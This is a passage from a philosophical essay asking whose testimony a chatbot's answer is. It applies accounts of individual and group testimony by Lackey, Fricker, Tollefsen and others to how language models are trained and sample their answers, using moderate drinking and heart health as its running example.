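# Whose Testimony Is a Language Model's Answer, and When Should It Be Trusted?

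## What testimony is and how a language model produces an answer

In philosophy, testimony is telling someone that something is so, whether in court or in everyday life. A parent gives testimony when telling a child its date of birth, and so does a passer-by giving directions or a historian writing a textbook. Gelfert (2018) notes in *Testimony* that most philosophers count it as an important source of knowledge, perhaps the only one that could supply as much knowledge as people ordinarily think they have. They disagree about how and when it provides knowledge.

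A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. The program learns from the writing of millions of people, a company trains it further, and it then answers questions in a single voice. People form beliefs from its answers, much as they do from a conversation or an encyclopedia. They may be taking the word of the people who wrote the training text, of the company, of the program itself, or of no one, and the grounds for trusting the answer depend on which it is.

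The question "Is moderate drinking good for the heart?" will serve as the example throughout. Older articles often reported that people who drank a little did better than people who drank nothing. Newer ones are more doubtful. Live Well News' *Moderate drinking and mortality* (2026) reports a 2023 analysis of 107 studies and 4.8 million people, which found no lower death rate among light drinkers once the analysts had adjusted for flaws in the comparison. That analysis covered deaths from all causes rather than heart disease alone, and expert bodies still disagree about the evidence. A model trained on a large part of the web has learned from both the old claim and its correction.

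### Broad and narrow definitions of testimony

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey has an influential, broad definition of testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets it out in two parts. In "speaker testimony", someone performs an act of communication and reasonably intends it to convey the information that p (where p is any claim), at least partly through its content. In "hearer testimony", the hearer reasonably takes an act of communication to convey that p through its content, whatever the speaker intended. Either is enough for testimony. Because the content must help convey the information, someone who says "good morning" in a hoarse voice does not testify that she has a cold, even if the hearer can tell that she has one.

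Lackey's definition of hearer testimony requires somebody to perform an act of communication. A reader can reasonably take a chatbot's answer about alcohol as conveying information, even if nothing in the machine intends anything, but that alone does not make the answer hearer testimony. *Testimony is not disjunctive* (2022) objects to Lackey's definition of testimony, arguing that the word "testimony" expresses several concepts rather than a single concept with two halves. If that is right, a chatbot might testify in one sense of the word and not in another, and two people who seem to disagree about whether it testifies might both be correct.

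The narrow definition identifies testimony with telling. *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (Hinchman, 2005) argues that a speaker who tells a hearer that p intends him to gain a reason to believe it just by recognising that she means to give him one. She invites him to take her word. Suppose a man plainly needs to know the time and a woman tells him it is noon. If he treats her remark as no reason to think so, he slights her, unless he merely distrusts her watch. If he had overheard her telling someone else, he could have ignored the remark without slighting anyone. The invitation also makes the speaker answerable to the hearer. If it turns out not to be noon, the man she told can demand her reasons and blame her for misleading him.

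So a person can learn from someone's words without taking that person's word. Townsend (2021), in *The Epistemology of Collective Testimony*, imagines an enemy who always tries to deceive you about some subject but is always wrong about it, so that what she tells you is true. If you knew both facts about her, you could learn a good deal from listening, but you would hardly be trusting her. People who ask whose word a chatbot's answer is are asking about testimony in this narrow sense, and they must allow that readers may learn from the answer without taking anyone's word for it.

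### What makes testimony worth believing

On one view, a speaker's words deserve acceptance because they pass on a belief that the speaker holds competently and expresses sincerely. Lackey's best-known counterexample is Stella, a creationist schoolteacher who has read the textbooks on evolution but does not believe them. She nevertheless teaches her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. Her pupils seem to come to know this, although Stella has no such belief to pass on.

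Lackey concludes that a hearer can gain knowledge from a statement that is reliable, or otherwise likely to lead to the truth, whatever the speaker believes. This statement view is the easiest to apply to a machine because it doesn't require the words to come from a mind. Townsend finds little fault with it as an account of how people acquire knowledge, but objects that it removes the difference between believing a person and reading an instrument such as a thermometer. How much this objection matters for chatbots depends on whether there is a person to believe when a chatbot answers.

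The remaining answer is the speaker's commitment. *Getting Told and Being Believed* describes the speaker as giving the hearer a reason to believe a statement by openly taking responsibility for its truth. One objection involves an eavesdropper. Suppose a friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and a stranger, Evelyn, overhears. She knows as much about your friend as you do and judges testimony equally well. Your friend has assured her of nothing, yet her belief seems as well founded as yours. Another objection is that accountability may not make people truthful. Drivers are accountable for speeding but speed anyway when they expect to get away with it. The philosopher Miranda Fricker replies that a person who tells you something owes the truth to you in particular, and that the prospect of your feeling betrayed keeps most speakers careful. How far it does so is an empirical question,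 as Townsend concedes. A chatbot has nothing obvious to lose from being blamed, though the company that sells it does.

A separate dispute is about when a hearer may believe what a speaker says. A traveller in a foreign city asks a passer-by for directions, and the passer-by says that the hotel is three blocks down the road. Reductionists hold that the traveller may believe this only if they have positive reasons, not themselves based on more testimony, to think the passer-by reliable, and no outstanding reason for doubt. The name comes from the idea that trust in testimony reduces to perception, memory and inference. Anti-reductionists hold that the traveller may believe the passer-by unless there is a reason not to.

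The case seems to favour the anti-reductionists, since the traveller seems entitled to start walking despite knowing almost nothing about the passer-by. Some reductionists answer that the setting itself gives the traveller reasons for trust. They add that a presumption of trust is too generous elsewhere, because it would also justify believing a random blogger. Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century philosopher who defended the presumption, based it on human nature. He held that people are disposed to tell the truth, to believe what others tell them, and to sense when a speaker is not to be trusted. That defence does not extend to a machine just because it writes like a helpful passer-by. A reader who wants to extend the presumption to chatbots needs another argument, and a reductionist will ask how often the system has been right on such questions before.

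### From training text to answer

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first stage, developers set those weights by having the network predict text. As Millière and Buckner explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), the network works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and estimates the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens so far:

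$$P(t_i \mid t_1, t_2, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

A well-trained model gives "be" a high probability after "To be or not to". The training procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights to reduce errors in its predictions, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The procedure does not require the model to keep a record of who wrote what.

The people who wrote the training text have the most obvious influence on a model's answer, but they do not decide how much their writing counts. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI and its partners released the data from every stage. The developers pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, including crawled web pages and a large collection of scientific PDFs. They removed duplicates, but they deliberately repeated text that scored well for quality. With this method, a newspaper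 story about red wine that a hundred websites copied might count once, and a cardiology review might count several times.

Commercial developers disclose less. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text. The sources include the public web archive Common Crawl, pages gathered by Anthropic's own crawler, licensed and other private datasets, printed texts, chats from users who allow their use, and text written by other AI models. Anthropic does not give the share of any source. Publishers can affect an answer by licensing their archives, and site owners can do so by blocking the crawler.

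Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. Given the question about drinking, it might write more quiz questions instead of an answer. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example dialogues; in preference training, it learns to favour the better of two candidate answers; in reinforcement learning, it receives rewards, often for results that a program can check. Post-training uses much less text than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 45 billion tokens for Olmo 3's post-training, less than one per cent of the pretraining figure.

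A different and much smaller group of people shapes this stage. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe, lists 2.1 million example dialogues and 150,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Of the dialogues, 302,406 come from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT, and 7,132 from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project. ChatGPT and its users have therefore helped shape how another organisation's model answers.

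Post-training may change more than the manner of a model's answers. On an influential view, a model learns what it knows in pretraining, and post-training mainly teaches it a format and a style. But *Represented but misread* (2026) distinguishes what a model represents internally from how it turns that into an answer, and reports that post-training can leave the representation largely intact and still alter the answer. The evidence comes from a narrow task, judging whether a human or an AI wrote a text, which models do worse after the training that makes them helpful assistants. This doesn't show that the same happens with questions about alcohol. If the separation holds more widely, though, a model could learn good information about drinking from its sources and still give a poor answer because of what its trainers rewarded.

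Post-training also teaches a model to call itself "I". In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) tracked two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo 2, through 66 pretraining checkpoints and, for OLMo 2, three stages of post-training. Fine-tuning on examples made OLMo 2 speak in the first person as an AI by default, and preference training then suppressed the other ways it had described itself. When a chatbot writes "I'd be cautious about claims that wine protects the heart", much of the impression that one speaker is vouching for something comes from the examples the developer chose.

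The weights are usually fixed before a reader types a question, and the remaining influences on the answer come through the model's input. One of these is the system prompt, the instructions that the model's developer, or another business building on the model, places ahead of the conversation. It can supply facts as well as set the tone. The software developer Simon Willison has published part of the prompt for Claude Opus 5. In it, Anthropic describes events later than the model's training data, states that the model knows of them "only from this notice", and tells it to confirm them if a user asks. No author in the pretraining data wrote that content. A wine retailer running a chatbot on another company's model could also use the system prompt to steer every answer about alcohol.

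With retrieval, the system searches the web or a database and adds what it finds to the model's input alongside the question. The answer then also depends on the search engine's operators, who decide which pages come first, and on the writers of those pages. If the search turned up the Live Well News article, the claim about light drinkers would have passed from the researchers behind 107 studies to the analysts who pooled them, and then to an editorial team, before the model rephrased it.

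Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Ettinger and colleagues trained one version of Olmo 3 to do this, partly on synthetic examples of long reasoning, and another to reply directly. On the alcohol question, a model might compare an old finding with the newer analysis, give the newer one more weight, and reach a conclusion that neither text contains. The people who wrote those texts supplied the finding and the analysis, but the developers had more influence on how the model weighs them, through the examples and rewards they chose.

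In the last step, the model computes probabilities for the next token, and the system picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Many systems draw the token at random in proportion to the probabilities, under settings that the developer controls, instead of always picking the most probable one. Suppose that after "Light drinking probably" a model gives "does" (on its way to "does not protect the heart") a probability of 0.7 and "lowers" a probability of 0.2. Then one reader in five will get an answer that starts toward the opposite conclusion, even though nobody involved has changed their mind. The reader's wording also affects the answer, since "Is wine good for me?" and "How harmful is wine?" give the model different text to continue.

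The fact that a language model is trained to predict tokens does not show that it cannot tell anybody anything. Millière and Buckner call this kind of inference the redescription fallacy. It mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does, and it leaves out post-training. How an answer was produced shows who contributed to it, but not whose testimony it is.

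### Five candidates for the testifier

Robin Hill, a computer science lecturer writing in Communications of the ACM, asks who the testifier is when a chatbot answers, and whether it has to be a single human. Hill suggests that an answer at least reports what a lot of people say on a topic, which is useful if those people are diverse and reasonably coherent. If so, the testifiers may be the individual source authors, each of whom said something about drinking, and the answer adds up what they said. Or the testifier may be the source authors as a group, as when a committee issues a report containing a sentence that no member would have written alone.

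Another possible testifier is the company. It chose the data, trained the model, wrote the system prompt and offers the service under its own name, so its chatbot might speak for it somewhat as a press officer does. Or the model itself may be the testifier, if it can have whatever testimony requires, which may include beliefs.

The fifth candidate is nobody. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a model trained on text inherits "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing", because the exchange has no speaker who takes responsibility for what the reader comes to believe. On this view, the answer about alcohol has the form of testimony because the model was trained on people's testimony. A reader may still learn something true about the heart from it, but only as one learns the temperature from a thermometer, by having some idea of how reliable the instrument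 is.

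## How the testimony of human groups is explained

Two of the possible testifiers behind a chatbot's answer are groups, namely the source authors taken together and the company. Philosophers took up group testimony late. In *Group Testimony?* (2012), Fricker knew of no paper on the subject before Tollefsen's *Group testimony* (2007).

Townsend uses a real example, a press conference on 24 July 2014 at which Benedicte Bjørnland, whom he describes as the head of the Norwegian Police Service, said there was a serious and credible threat of a terrorist attack on Norway within days. Townsend argues that the police service itself was testifying, because Bjørnland's office, the setting and the service's public role made her words the service's own. The same is true of a company's press officer. Bjørnland could have had no opinion about the threat, or privately doubted it, without breaking any rule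 of honest testimony. Philosophers have given four main answers to why somebody watching at home should believe the warning, and Townsend tests them by inventing different stories of what happened inside the police service before the warning went out.

### Adding up the members' beliefs

The oldest answer explains a group's testimony by what its members believe. In the seventeenth century, the political philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that a group could speak by authorising someone to express the views of most of its members. In 1975, Anthony Quinton stated the general idea that saying a group has a belief or wish is an indirect way of saying that its members have it. On this summative account, viewers who believe Bjørnland are relying on police officers who know about the threat, and the warning is trustworthy because those officers' beliefs are.

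Many claims about groups are true simply because they are true of enough members. Hawley, in *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations* (2017), gives the example of a class that reliably brings its textbooks because enough of the students do. "Cardiologists doubt that wine protects the heart" probably means only that most cardiologists doubt it, and anyone can check this by asking them. Lackey explains in Richard Marshall's interview *on testimony* that a summative account even allows a group to testify to something its members have not yet said, if all or some of them would testify to it given the opportunity.

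Townsend objects with a case in which nobody in the group believes what it tells the public. Suppose that the police service warns the public if and only if a threat is serious, credible and imminent, and that it gives each of the three questions to a different expert. One finds the threat serious, another credible and the third imminent. They disagree about one another's questions, but each accepts the others' authority to answer them for the service. Bjørnland has no view and leaves it to the experts. The service then issues a warning that no individual in it believes. Yet the service has done everything right, and the public seems entitled to believe the warning. A summativist has to deny this, because the members have no belief for the warning to express.

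The warning is credible because a competent person answered each question, and the summative account cannot accommodate that fact. The warning would not become more credible if somebody came to believe all of it. That might eventually happen, since an expert who accepts that a colleague knows better would normally change her own mind.

A group can reach the same position by voting, without anyone deferring. Suppose all three experts answer all three questions, and the service adopts the majority answer to each.

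| | Serious? | Credible? | Imminent? | All three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Expert B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Expert C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 3–0 |

The service's policy requires a warning if the service counts the experts' votes question by question, but forbids one if it asks each expert for an overall verdict. Political theorists call this pattern the discursive dilemma.

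The vote is a weaker objection to the summative account than Townsend's story, because the warning it produces is much less reliable. Suppose that each expert answers each question correctly four times in five, that their errors and the three questions are independent, and that yes and no were equally likely beforehand. The dissenter on each question cancels one of the two yes votes, so the majority's yes is 80 per cent likely to be right. The chance that the threat is serious, credible and imminent is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. If a specialist who is right 19 times in 20 answers each question alone, the chance rises to 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86 per cent. The reliability of a statement that no member believes therefore depends on how the group reached it.

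The vote also shows that the phrase "a group's view" is ambiguous. The political philosopher Christian List distinguishes three kinds of collective attitude. An aggregate attitude is a summary of individual attitudes, such as the average of cardiologists' estimates of the risk from light drinking. A common attitude is one that all the members hold, each aware that the others hold it too. A corporate attitude belongs to an organised group that can act on it, as when a heart association adopts an official position on alcohol and writes its advice to fit. A pollster who tabulated the three experts' answers would get an aggregate result of yes, yes and yes. If the police service adopts that result and issues a warning because of it, the result becomes the service's corporate attitude. Nobody has changed their mind, but the public can now ask an organisation to defend the view.

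### A view that belongs to the group

Tollefsen argues that sometimes the group itself testifies, and that its testimony is then distinct from that of all or some of its members. On Townsend's reading of this non-summative account, the group has a belief of its own, and its testimony deserves trust when the group formed that belief competently and expresses it faithfully. In the interview with Marshall, Lackey describes the kind of everyday case that philosophers use to defend the idea that groups have beliefs. A university department agrees to put forward an applicant as the best candidate for its doctoral programme, although no member thinks that this applicant is the best. They all think that the administration is most likely to approve this one.

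Tollefsen's example is a panel of geneticists, appointed by the US National Academies of Science, that reported in 1956 on the genetic risks of radiation. Beatty's *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006) examines how the panel weighed the value of consensus against that of reporting its disagreements accurately. The members disagreed substantially about the risks, but they thought the public needed a single account. As Townsend retells the story, they discussed, drafted and even voted until they had a report they could all sign, and they deliberately left out their disagreements. Tollefsen calls the result a paradigm case of group testimony. The members had agreed on which claims would stand as the panel's view, though they still disagreed about how dangerous radiation was. Some later critics deny that the panel wrote or approved the version for the public. If they are right, that version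 was not the panel's testimony on Tollefsen's account either, because the panel never agreed on it.

The example shows that, on this account, a group can testify only if it can settle on a view and keep to it, since relying on someone's word "presupposes that the other has a steady mind" (Tollefsen, quoted by Townsend). The group needs a recognised way of stating the view, such as a spokesperson or a published report, so that people can tell that the words are the group's. If testimony is telling, the group must also address somebody and invite them to take its word. A panel with a chair, a vote and a publisher can do all of this. It is much less clear that a language model's source authors can, since most of them merely happened to write about the same subjects.

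Townsend objects that a group can adopt a view for reasons unrelated to its truth. Suppose the police service faces severe budget cuts, which the government would drop if the country seemed to be under threat. When the latest threat arrives, the leading officers agree to let "the threat is serious, credible and imminent" stand as the service's view, and they announce it. On the most widely held account of collective belief, a group believes whatever its members openly let stand as its view, so the police service believes its own warning. It even has the right kind of reason for a group belief, because saving jobs is a good reason for a group to adopt a position, though it gives a person no reason to think the position true. The service therefore counts as sincere and competent, but the public still has no reason to believe it.

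Lackey draws a different lesson from a similar case. She thinks the group is plainly lying, and she objects that the popular account of collective belief cannot classify the announcement as a lie. As she explains to Marshall, she holds that a group believes something only if at least some of the relevant members do. A group may still accept a claim, or have it as its public view, without believing it, much as a judge may treat a defendant as innocent in her professional role while privately thinking him guilty.

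This does not let groups escape responsibility by keeping their members ignorant. Lackey considers a corporation that deliberately gives each of three facts to a separate set of employees, so that nobody can accuse it of knowing all three. Under the legal doctrine of collective knowledge, a court can combine what the employees know and attribute it all to the corporation. Lackey thinks the court doesn't need to attribute any such knowledge or belief to the corporation. It can hold the corporation responsible for what it should have known, given what its employees knew and their duty to share it.

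Tollefsen rejects both the anti-reductionist presumption of trust for groups and the demand that hearers check up on the individual members. She says hearers can instead use mechanisms that monitor the group as a whole, along with their background knowledge of similar groups. Townsend replies that monitoring does not solve the problem, because a group can be sincere and competent by the standards of collective belief and still give nobody a reason to believe it. He is right about the theory, but Tollefsen's advice would help somebody who had to decide whether to believe the police. A history of groundless warnings, or news of the coming budget vote, would cast doubt on the invented threat by showing that statements from the police were unreliable. The explanation would then no longer involve the group's belief.

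### Relying on the statement

Lackey's statement view holds that the reliability of a speaker's words matters, not the speaker's beliefs. She applies this view to groups with hardly any change. Philosophers call the result deflationary because it explains what people learn from groups without assuming that groups have beliefs or knowledge of their own.

Her example, as Townsend presents it, is Sam, a spokesperson for the UN Population Commission who is not one of its members. Sam compiles the data that members submit and is free to combine separate items and draw simple inferences from them. Sam compares the historical birth rate of Latinos in the United States from one source with the latest figures from another, and states that the rate is rising. No member of the commission believes this, because no member is aware of it. The statement may still be reliable, and if it is, the public can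 learn from it.

Lackey leaves open whether the reliability consists in the record of everyone who has held Sam's job, Sam's own record, or Sam's intellectual virtues. These can conflict. If a careless newcomer takes over a post in which every predecessor was accurate, the record of the post suggests that the newcomer's first statement is reliable, but the newcomer's habits suggest otherwise. A reader who knows only which office issued the statement cannot tell whether it is reliable.

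Lackey also thinks that a hearer needs some positive reason for trust. In the interview with Marshall, she imagines a person who finds a diary an alien dropped. The diary appears to be in English and begins with the claim that tigers have eaten some inhabitants of the alien's planet. The claim is true, and the alien is a reliable diarist. But the finder has no idea whether aliens write diaries truthfully or as a kind of fiction, or whether their words mean what they mean on Earth. Lackey concludes that the finder is not justified in believing the claim. Readers of a human group's testimony are rarely in that position, since most know roughly what a population commission does and why it publishes figures.

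In *Group Assertion*, Lackey describes her view as inflationary about metaphysics but deflationary about knowledge. She thinks that groups really do assert things, most often through an authorised spokesperson, but that we don't need a special theory of knowledge to explain what people learn from those assertions. On this view, someone can blame a commission for a false report while judging the report as they would any other statement.

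Townsend objects that the statement view treats a speaker like an instrument, and he extends this objection to groups with another story about the police. The law now requires the service to consult the prime minister before it informs the public. The head of the service emails the prime minister's office about the threat, and somebody leaks the email to the press. The prime minister and the public read the same words and both come to know about the threat, but the service invited only the prime minister to take its word. If the warning turns out to be false, she can accuse it of misleading her, while the public can only complain that the service is incompetent. On Lackey's account, they all learned of the threat in the same way, because the leak does not make the statement less reliable.

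Lackey would not regard this as a mistake, because she thinks people who overhear a statement receive testimony just as its addressee does. Townsend admits that his objection will not persuade anyone who rejects his narrower definition. The story also gives no reason to think that the public's belief is less secure than the prime minister's. The public lacks only a claim on the police service, and Fricker's account starts from the value of such a claim.

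### A group that gives its word

Fricker takes a distinction from the philosopher Edward Craig between a good informant and a source of information. A friend who comes home from a match with a sunburnt nose is a source of information about the afternoon's weather, and so is a friend who comes in muttering that he forgot his sun cream. A friend who answers your question about the weather is an informant, and he also accepts responsibility for what you come to believe. Fricker argues that some groups can accept this responsibility too.

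Fricker's example is a committee that a government appoints to inform the public about the health risks of certain food additives. To explain how a committee can accept responsibility, she borrows the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's idea of a joint commitment. People form one when each expresses willingness, perhaps tacitly, to do something with the others as a body, and they all know that the rest have done so. The others may then rebuke anyone who simply stops. The committee's members jointly commit to being trustworthy about additives, since that is part of their job, and by publishing their report they invite the public to trust them. Suppose it emerges six months later that some members accepted lavish hospitality from a food company and softened what they wrote about its products. On Fricker's view, the committee has betrayed each citizen who took its word, which is worse than misinforming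 them.

Townsend favours this account because it handles the cases that the other accounts struggle with. When three specialists divide the questions between them, nobody believes the whole warning, but the police service's commitment to the public is still credible because the procedure is sound and the service would face heavy blame for a mistake. When the service invents a threat to save its budget, its motive undermines the commitment. In the story of the leaked email, the service has made a commitment to the prime minister but not to the public.

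It is harder to say how much the commitment adds to the case for believing a group. Fricker concedes that an assurance cannot make up for missing grounds for trust. For example, a dentist who starts his drill and then pauses to assure you that he is qualified only makes you trust him less. She also grants that an eavesdropper's grounds for belief may be as strong as the addressee's. She claims only that the grounds differ in kind, because the addressee can let the speaker take responsibility for the belief and hold the speaker to that responsibility.

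Townsend addresses whether the prospect of blame keeps testifiers careful by citing some evidence that commitments affect behaviour, but this evidence is about individuals. Patients were more likely to follow a treatment if they had promised to, and people bought healthier food after making pledges. A committee may respond differently, because it can dissolve before anyone discovers a mistake and its members can blame one another.

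Hawley asks whether people need to think of groups as trustworthy at all, or whether reliability is enough. Campers rely on a tent to keep them dry but do not resent it when it leaks. Among people, the difference between trust and reliance matters morally. Hawley relies on the head teacher of a nearby school to let noisy children out at midday, because the noise reminds her to take her lunch break, but the head teacher would not wrong her by keeping them indoors. She argues that people would lose little by dropping the distinction for groups. In a passage that Townsend quotes, she suggests treating groups as producing statements through internal mechanisms, and asking whether those mechanisms tend to produce truths or falsehoods.

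Hawley concludes only that a theory of groups need not allow for trustworthy groups, not that groups cannot be trustworthy. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, agrees that Hawley's arguments shift the burden of proof to those who want to speak of trusting groups, but thinks they can meet this burden. For Bennett, trusting somebody means relying on them because of a favourable view of their practical rationality, especially their commitments. An organisation can have commitments even if it feels no goodwill towards anyone.

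Faulkner (2018), in *Collective Testimony and Collective Knowledge*, raises a narrower doubt about how often Fricker's account applies. He accepts that a ship's captain might feel betrayed by a navigation team that gave him the wrong position, since the team was answering his particular need to know. But the citizen who reads about food additives is an anonymous member of the public. Faulkner thinks this citizen would be indignant, perhaps resentful, about corruption on the committee, but would not feel personally betrayed. Fricker sees no difficulty, because a group can address the public in general and the committee exists to do that. They disagree partly about what people feel, and neither offers evidence about it. Whether the committee's masters and readers would feel betrayed or only indignant, it has a reason to take care if they will hold it to account.

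### Collective knowledge without a collective knower

Faulkner's own proposal starts from work that nobody could do alone. Before satellite navigation, a team of eight brought the USS Palau, an American naval ship, into port. Every three minutes they took bearings on three landmarks and measured the depth of the water. The plotter then marked the ship's position on a chart and checked it against the depth. An experiment on short-lived "charm" particles, which John Hardwig made famous among philosophers, required 99 physicists and 280 person-years of data analysis.

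No single physicist has all the evidence for the charm result. Hardwig therefore thought that either a person can know the result without having the evidence for it, or only the community knows it. He preferred the second view.

Faulkner thinks there is a way out of the dilemma. He imagines a Dr N, who publishes a discovery that everybody ignores. Dr N and the paper's reviewers then die, so no living person knows the result. Faulkner denies that a group can know something that none of its members knows. Yet a scientist who finds the journal in a library can learn the result. Faulkner proposes that a result is collective knowledge if the right kind of evidence and argument supports it and the community has access to that support. Dr N's result meets both conditions, because the article is in the library and some scientists still have the background to understand it.

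The proposal also explains what Faulkner finds missing in Lackey's account. In 1919, photographs of a solar eclipse appeared to confirm Einstein's general theory of relativity. By Faulkner's account, the astronomer Arthur Eddington had discarded 18 photographic plates that would have counted against the theory. If Eddington had instead discarded nothing and the experiment had succeeded as he reported, the theory would still be true and the *New York Times* would have printed the same story, so Faulkner argues that the story is equally reliable in both cases. But its readers seem better placed if the story is based on a sound experiment. Historians dispute whether Eddington had good grounds for setting the plates aside, but the argument depends only on the possibility that he did not.

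A defender of Lackey could reply that a biased experiment is not a reliable way of producing true reports, even if it produced one here. That seems right, but the defender would then be conceding much of what Faulkner wants, because judging how reliable the newspaper story was would require examining what Eddington did with the plates, not just the newspaper and its record.

Faulkner's proposal has the odd consequence that there can be knowledge nobody has. He also sets aside when it is reasonable to accept a group's word. But when readers cannot identify a speaker, they can still check his two conditions, which are that the right kind of evidence for the claim exists and that someone can still access it.

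### Wikipedia

Thousands of volunteers edit Wikipedia, and most of them never meet. In *Wikipedia and the Epistemology of Testimony* (2009), Tollefsen asks whether Wikipedia's entries are a collection of statements by individuals, or by some subset of them, or testimony from Wikipedia itself. A sentence about alcohol and heart disease might contain one editor's wording, another's figure and a third's qualification, added after an argument. Perhaps none of them would have written the whole sentence that way. As Faulkner notes, a collectively edited page also has no spokesperson, so nobody has the role that Bjørnland or Sam has. Lackey distinguishes coordinated assertion by a group from a mere collection of individual assertions, such as an article whose co-authors each wrote a different part. A Wikipedia article could be either, depending on how much its editors have revised one another's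 sentences.

Tollefsen's requirement of a steady mind comes from this paper, and that requirement explains why only mature articles can plausibly count as Wikipedia's testimony. If two editors are still reversing each other's changes every hour, there is no settled view for the article to express, and a sentence in it is at most the testimony of whoever typed it last. An article that many editors have checked, disputed and then left standing has gone through something like the radiation panel's drafting and voting.

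Tollefsen opens the paper with a passage in which Hobbes describes belief based on another person's word as "Faith in the man". Readers of Wikipedia rarely know who wrote an article, so they usually can't base their trust on the author. They have to judge the system by whether its rules require published sources, how quickly editors remove errors, and how its articles have compared with other reference works. This is the kind of monitoring Tollefsen recommended for groups in general, since it tests the group without testing each member.

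Fricker agrees with much of this but does not think it makes Wikipedia a testifier. Tollefsen considers whether Wikipedia could gradually become one as it grows more stable and better at regulating itself. For Fricker, those improvements make it a better source of information. She calls it an active source because people deliberately put information into it, whereas a sunburnt nose is a passive source of information about the weather. In her view, Wikipedia would testify only if its contributors could jointly commit themselves to being trustworthy.

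She takes a similar view of an imaginary news service that collects reports from newspapers, names its sources and tells nobody anything itself. If a newspaper is to blame for a false story, it has betrayed the readers it told the story to. If the service mixes up its dates and includes last week's news in this week's summary, it has let its readers down, but it has not broken its word, because it never gave them its word.

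## The view that an answer adds up what many authors said

Fricker's imaginary news service names the newspapers it draws on, so its readers know whose reports they are getting. A chatbot that answers from its weights usually names no sources. On the summative reading, its answer is still a report of what other people have said, so the answer about alcohol tells the reader roughly what people who wrote about alcohol said. This requires only that enough of them said it. They do not need to have a chair, take a vote or know of one another, and the model does not need to believe anything.

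In a Communications of the ACM column, Hill suggests a standard of truth for such answers, "true according to lots of people who know", and compares it to the one people apply to dictionaries and encyclopedias. Hill thinks agreement among many contributors would seem to justify a belief, though how much it does so depends on whether they reached their views independently. Hill also warns that hand-coding or restricted input may make an answer less informative about people's views. This warning matters a good deal for chatbots because they undergo post-training.

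### Models as summaries of human writing

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, by Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), makes the fullest case for seeing models as summaries. They compare large models with writing, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for instance, compresses a huge amount of detail about production into one figure that a buyer can act on without knowing the detail. Election results and national income statistics work similarly. All of them are "lossy", meaning that they leave out information that nobody can recover from the summary. They argue that somebody who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is really dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier job applicants and millions of other letter writers.

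Farrell and Shalizi, two of the four authors, extend this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*. They hold that a language model creates social relations between its users and the people who wrote its training text. Users have the illusion of dealing only with a machine because these relations pass through one. Farrell and Shalizi say that anyone with enough access to the model and its data could trace an answer back to particular texts and their writers.

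This account explains where the information in an answer comes from, but not whether the source authors are telling the reader anything. When the price of coffee rises after a bad harvest, the price carries information about the harvest, yet no grower has told the buyer about it. Farrell and colleagues themselves say that models, like markets, reorganise and reconstruct information, which is more than a library catalogue does. In List's terms, a price or a model's answer would be an aggregate attitude.

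The people who wrote the old articles on wine were telling their own readers something. A chatbot user who receives a blend of the writers' claims is more like the eavesdropper Evelyn. Lackey counts eavesdroppers as receiving testimony, so she could accept that the user is learning from the writers' testimony, provided that the blend preserves what they said. Hinchman could not accept this, since the writers never invited the user to trust them. For both philosophers, it matters whether the model adds up the writers' statements accurately.

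### How training turns frequencies into probabilities

Suppose that 100 training texts contain the words "Light drinking probably". In 70 of them the next word is "does", on the way to "does not protect the heart", and in 30 it is "lowers", on the way to "lowers the risk of heart disease". Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to "does", so that "lowers" gets 1 − *p*. For each text, the training procedure charges the model a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. The average penalty is

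$$L(p) = -0.7 \ln p - 0.3 \ln (1-p)$$

The penalty is smallest when 0.7/*p* equals 0.3/(1 − *p*), so when *p* = 0.7. A model that gave "does" a probability of 0.9 would do a little better on the 70 texts but much worse on the other 30, and its average penalty would rise from 0.61 to 0.76. Prediction training therefore pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training text. Real sentences rarely recur word for word, so a model has to estimate most of these frequencies from similar texts.

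One of the settings that control how the system then draws a word is the temperature, written *T*, which changes each probability $p_i$ to

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay at 70/30. At 0.5, the formula squares them, which gives 0.49 and 0.09, and rescales them to add up to one, so the split becomes about 84/16. As the temperature approaches zero, the system always chooses the more likely word, and the split becomes 100/0. A temperature of 2 narrows the split to about 60/40.

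So the same model can produce something like a random author's opinion or a majority verdict, depending on its temperature. At a temperature of 1, a thousand readers would receive answers in roughly the proportions found in the texts, but each would see only one answer and couldn't tell from it how the texts were split. At a temperature near zero, they would all get the majority's answer, and the 30 texts would have no visible effect. In both cases, a reader learns about the minority only if the answer mentions it.

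The system can also get the majority view wrong, because it chooses between words rather than claims. Suppose that 40 of 100 texts continue with "lowers", while the other 60 deny the benefit in different words: 20 continue with "does", 20 with "has" (as in "has no effect on") and 20 with "fails". A system that always picks the most likely next word will write "lowers", even though most of the texts deny the benefit, because the denials are split among three words.

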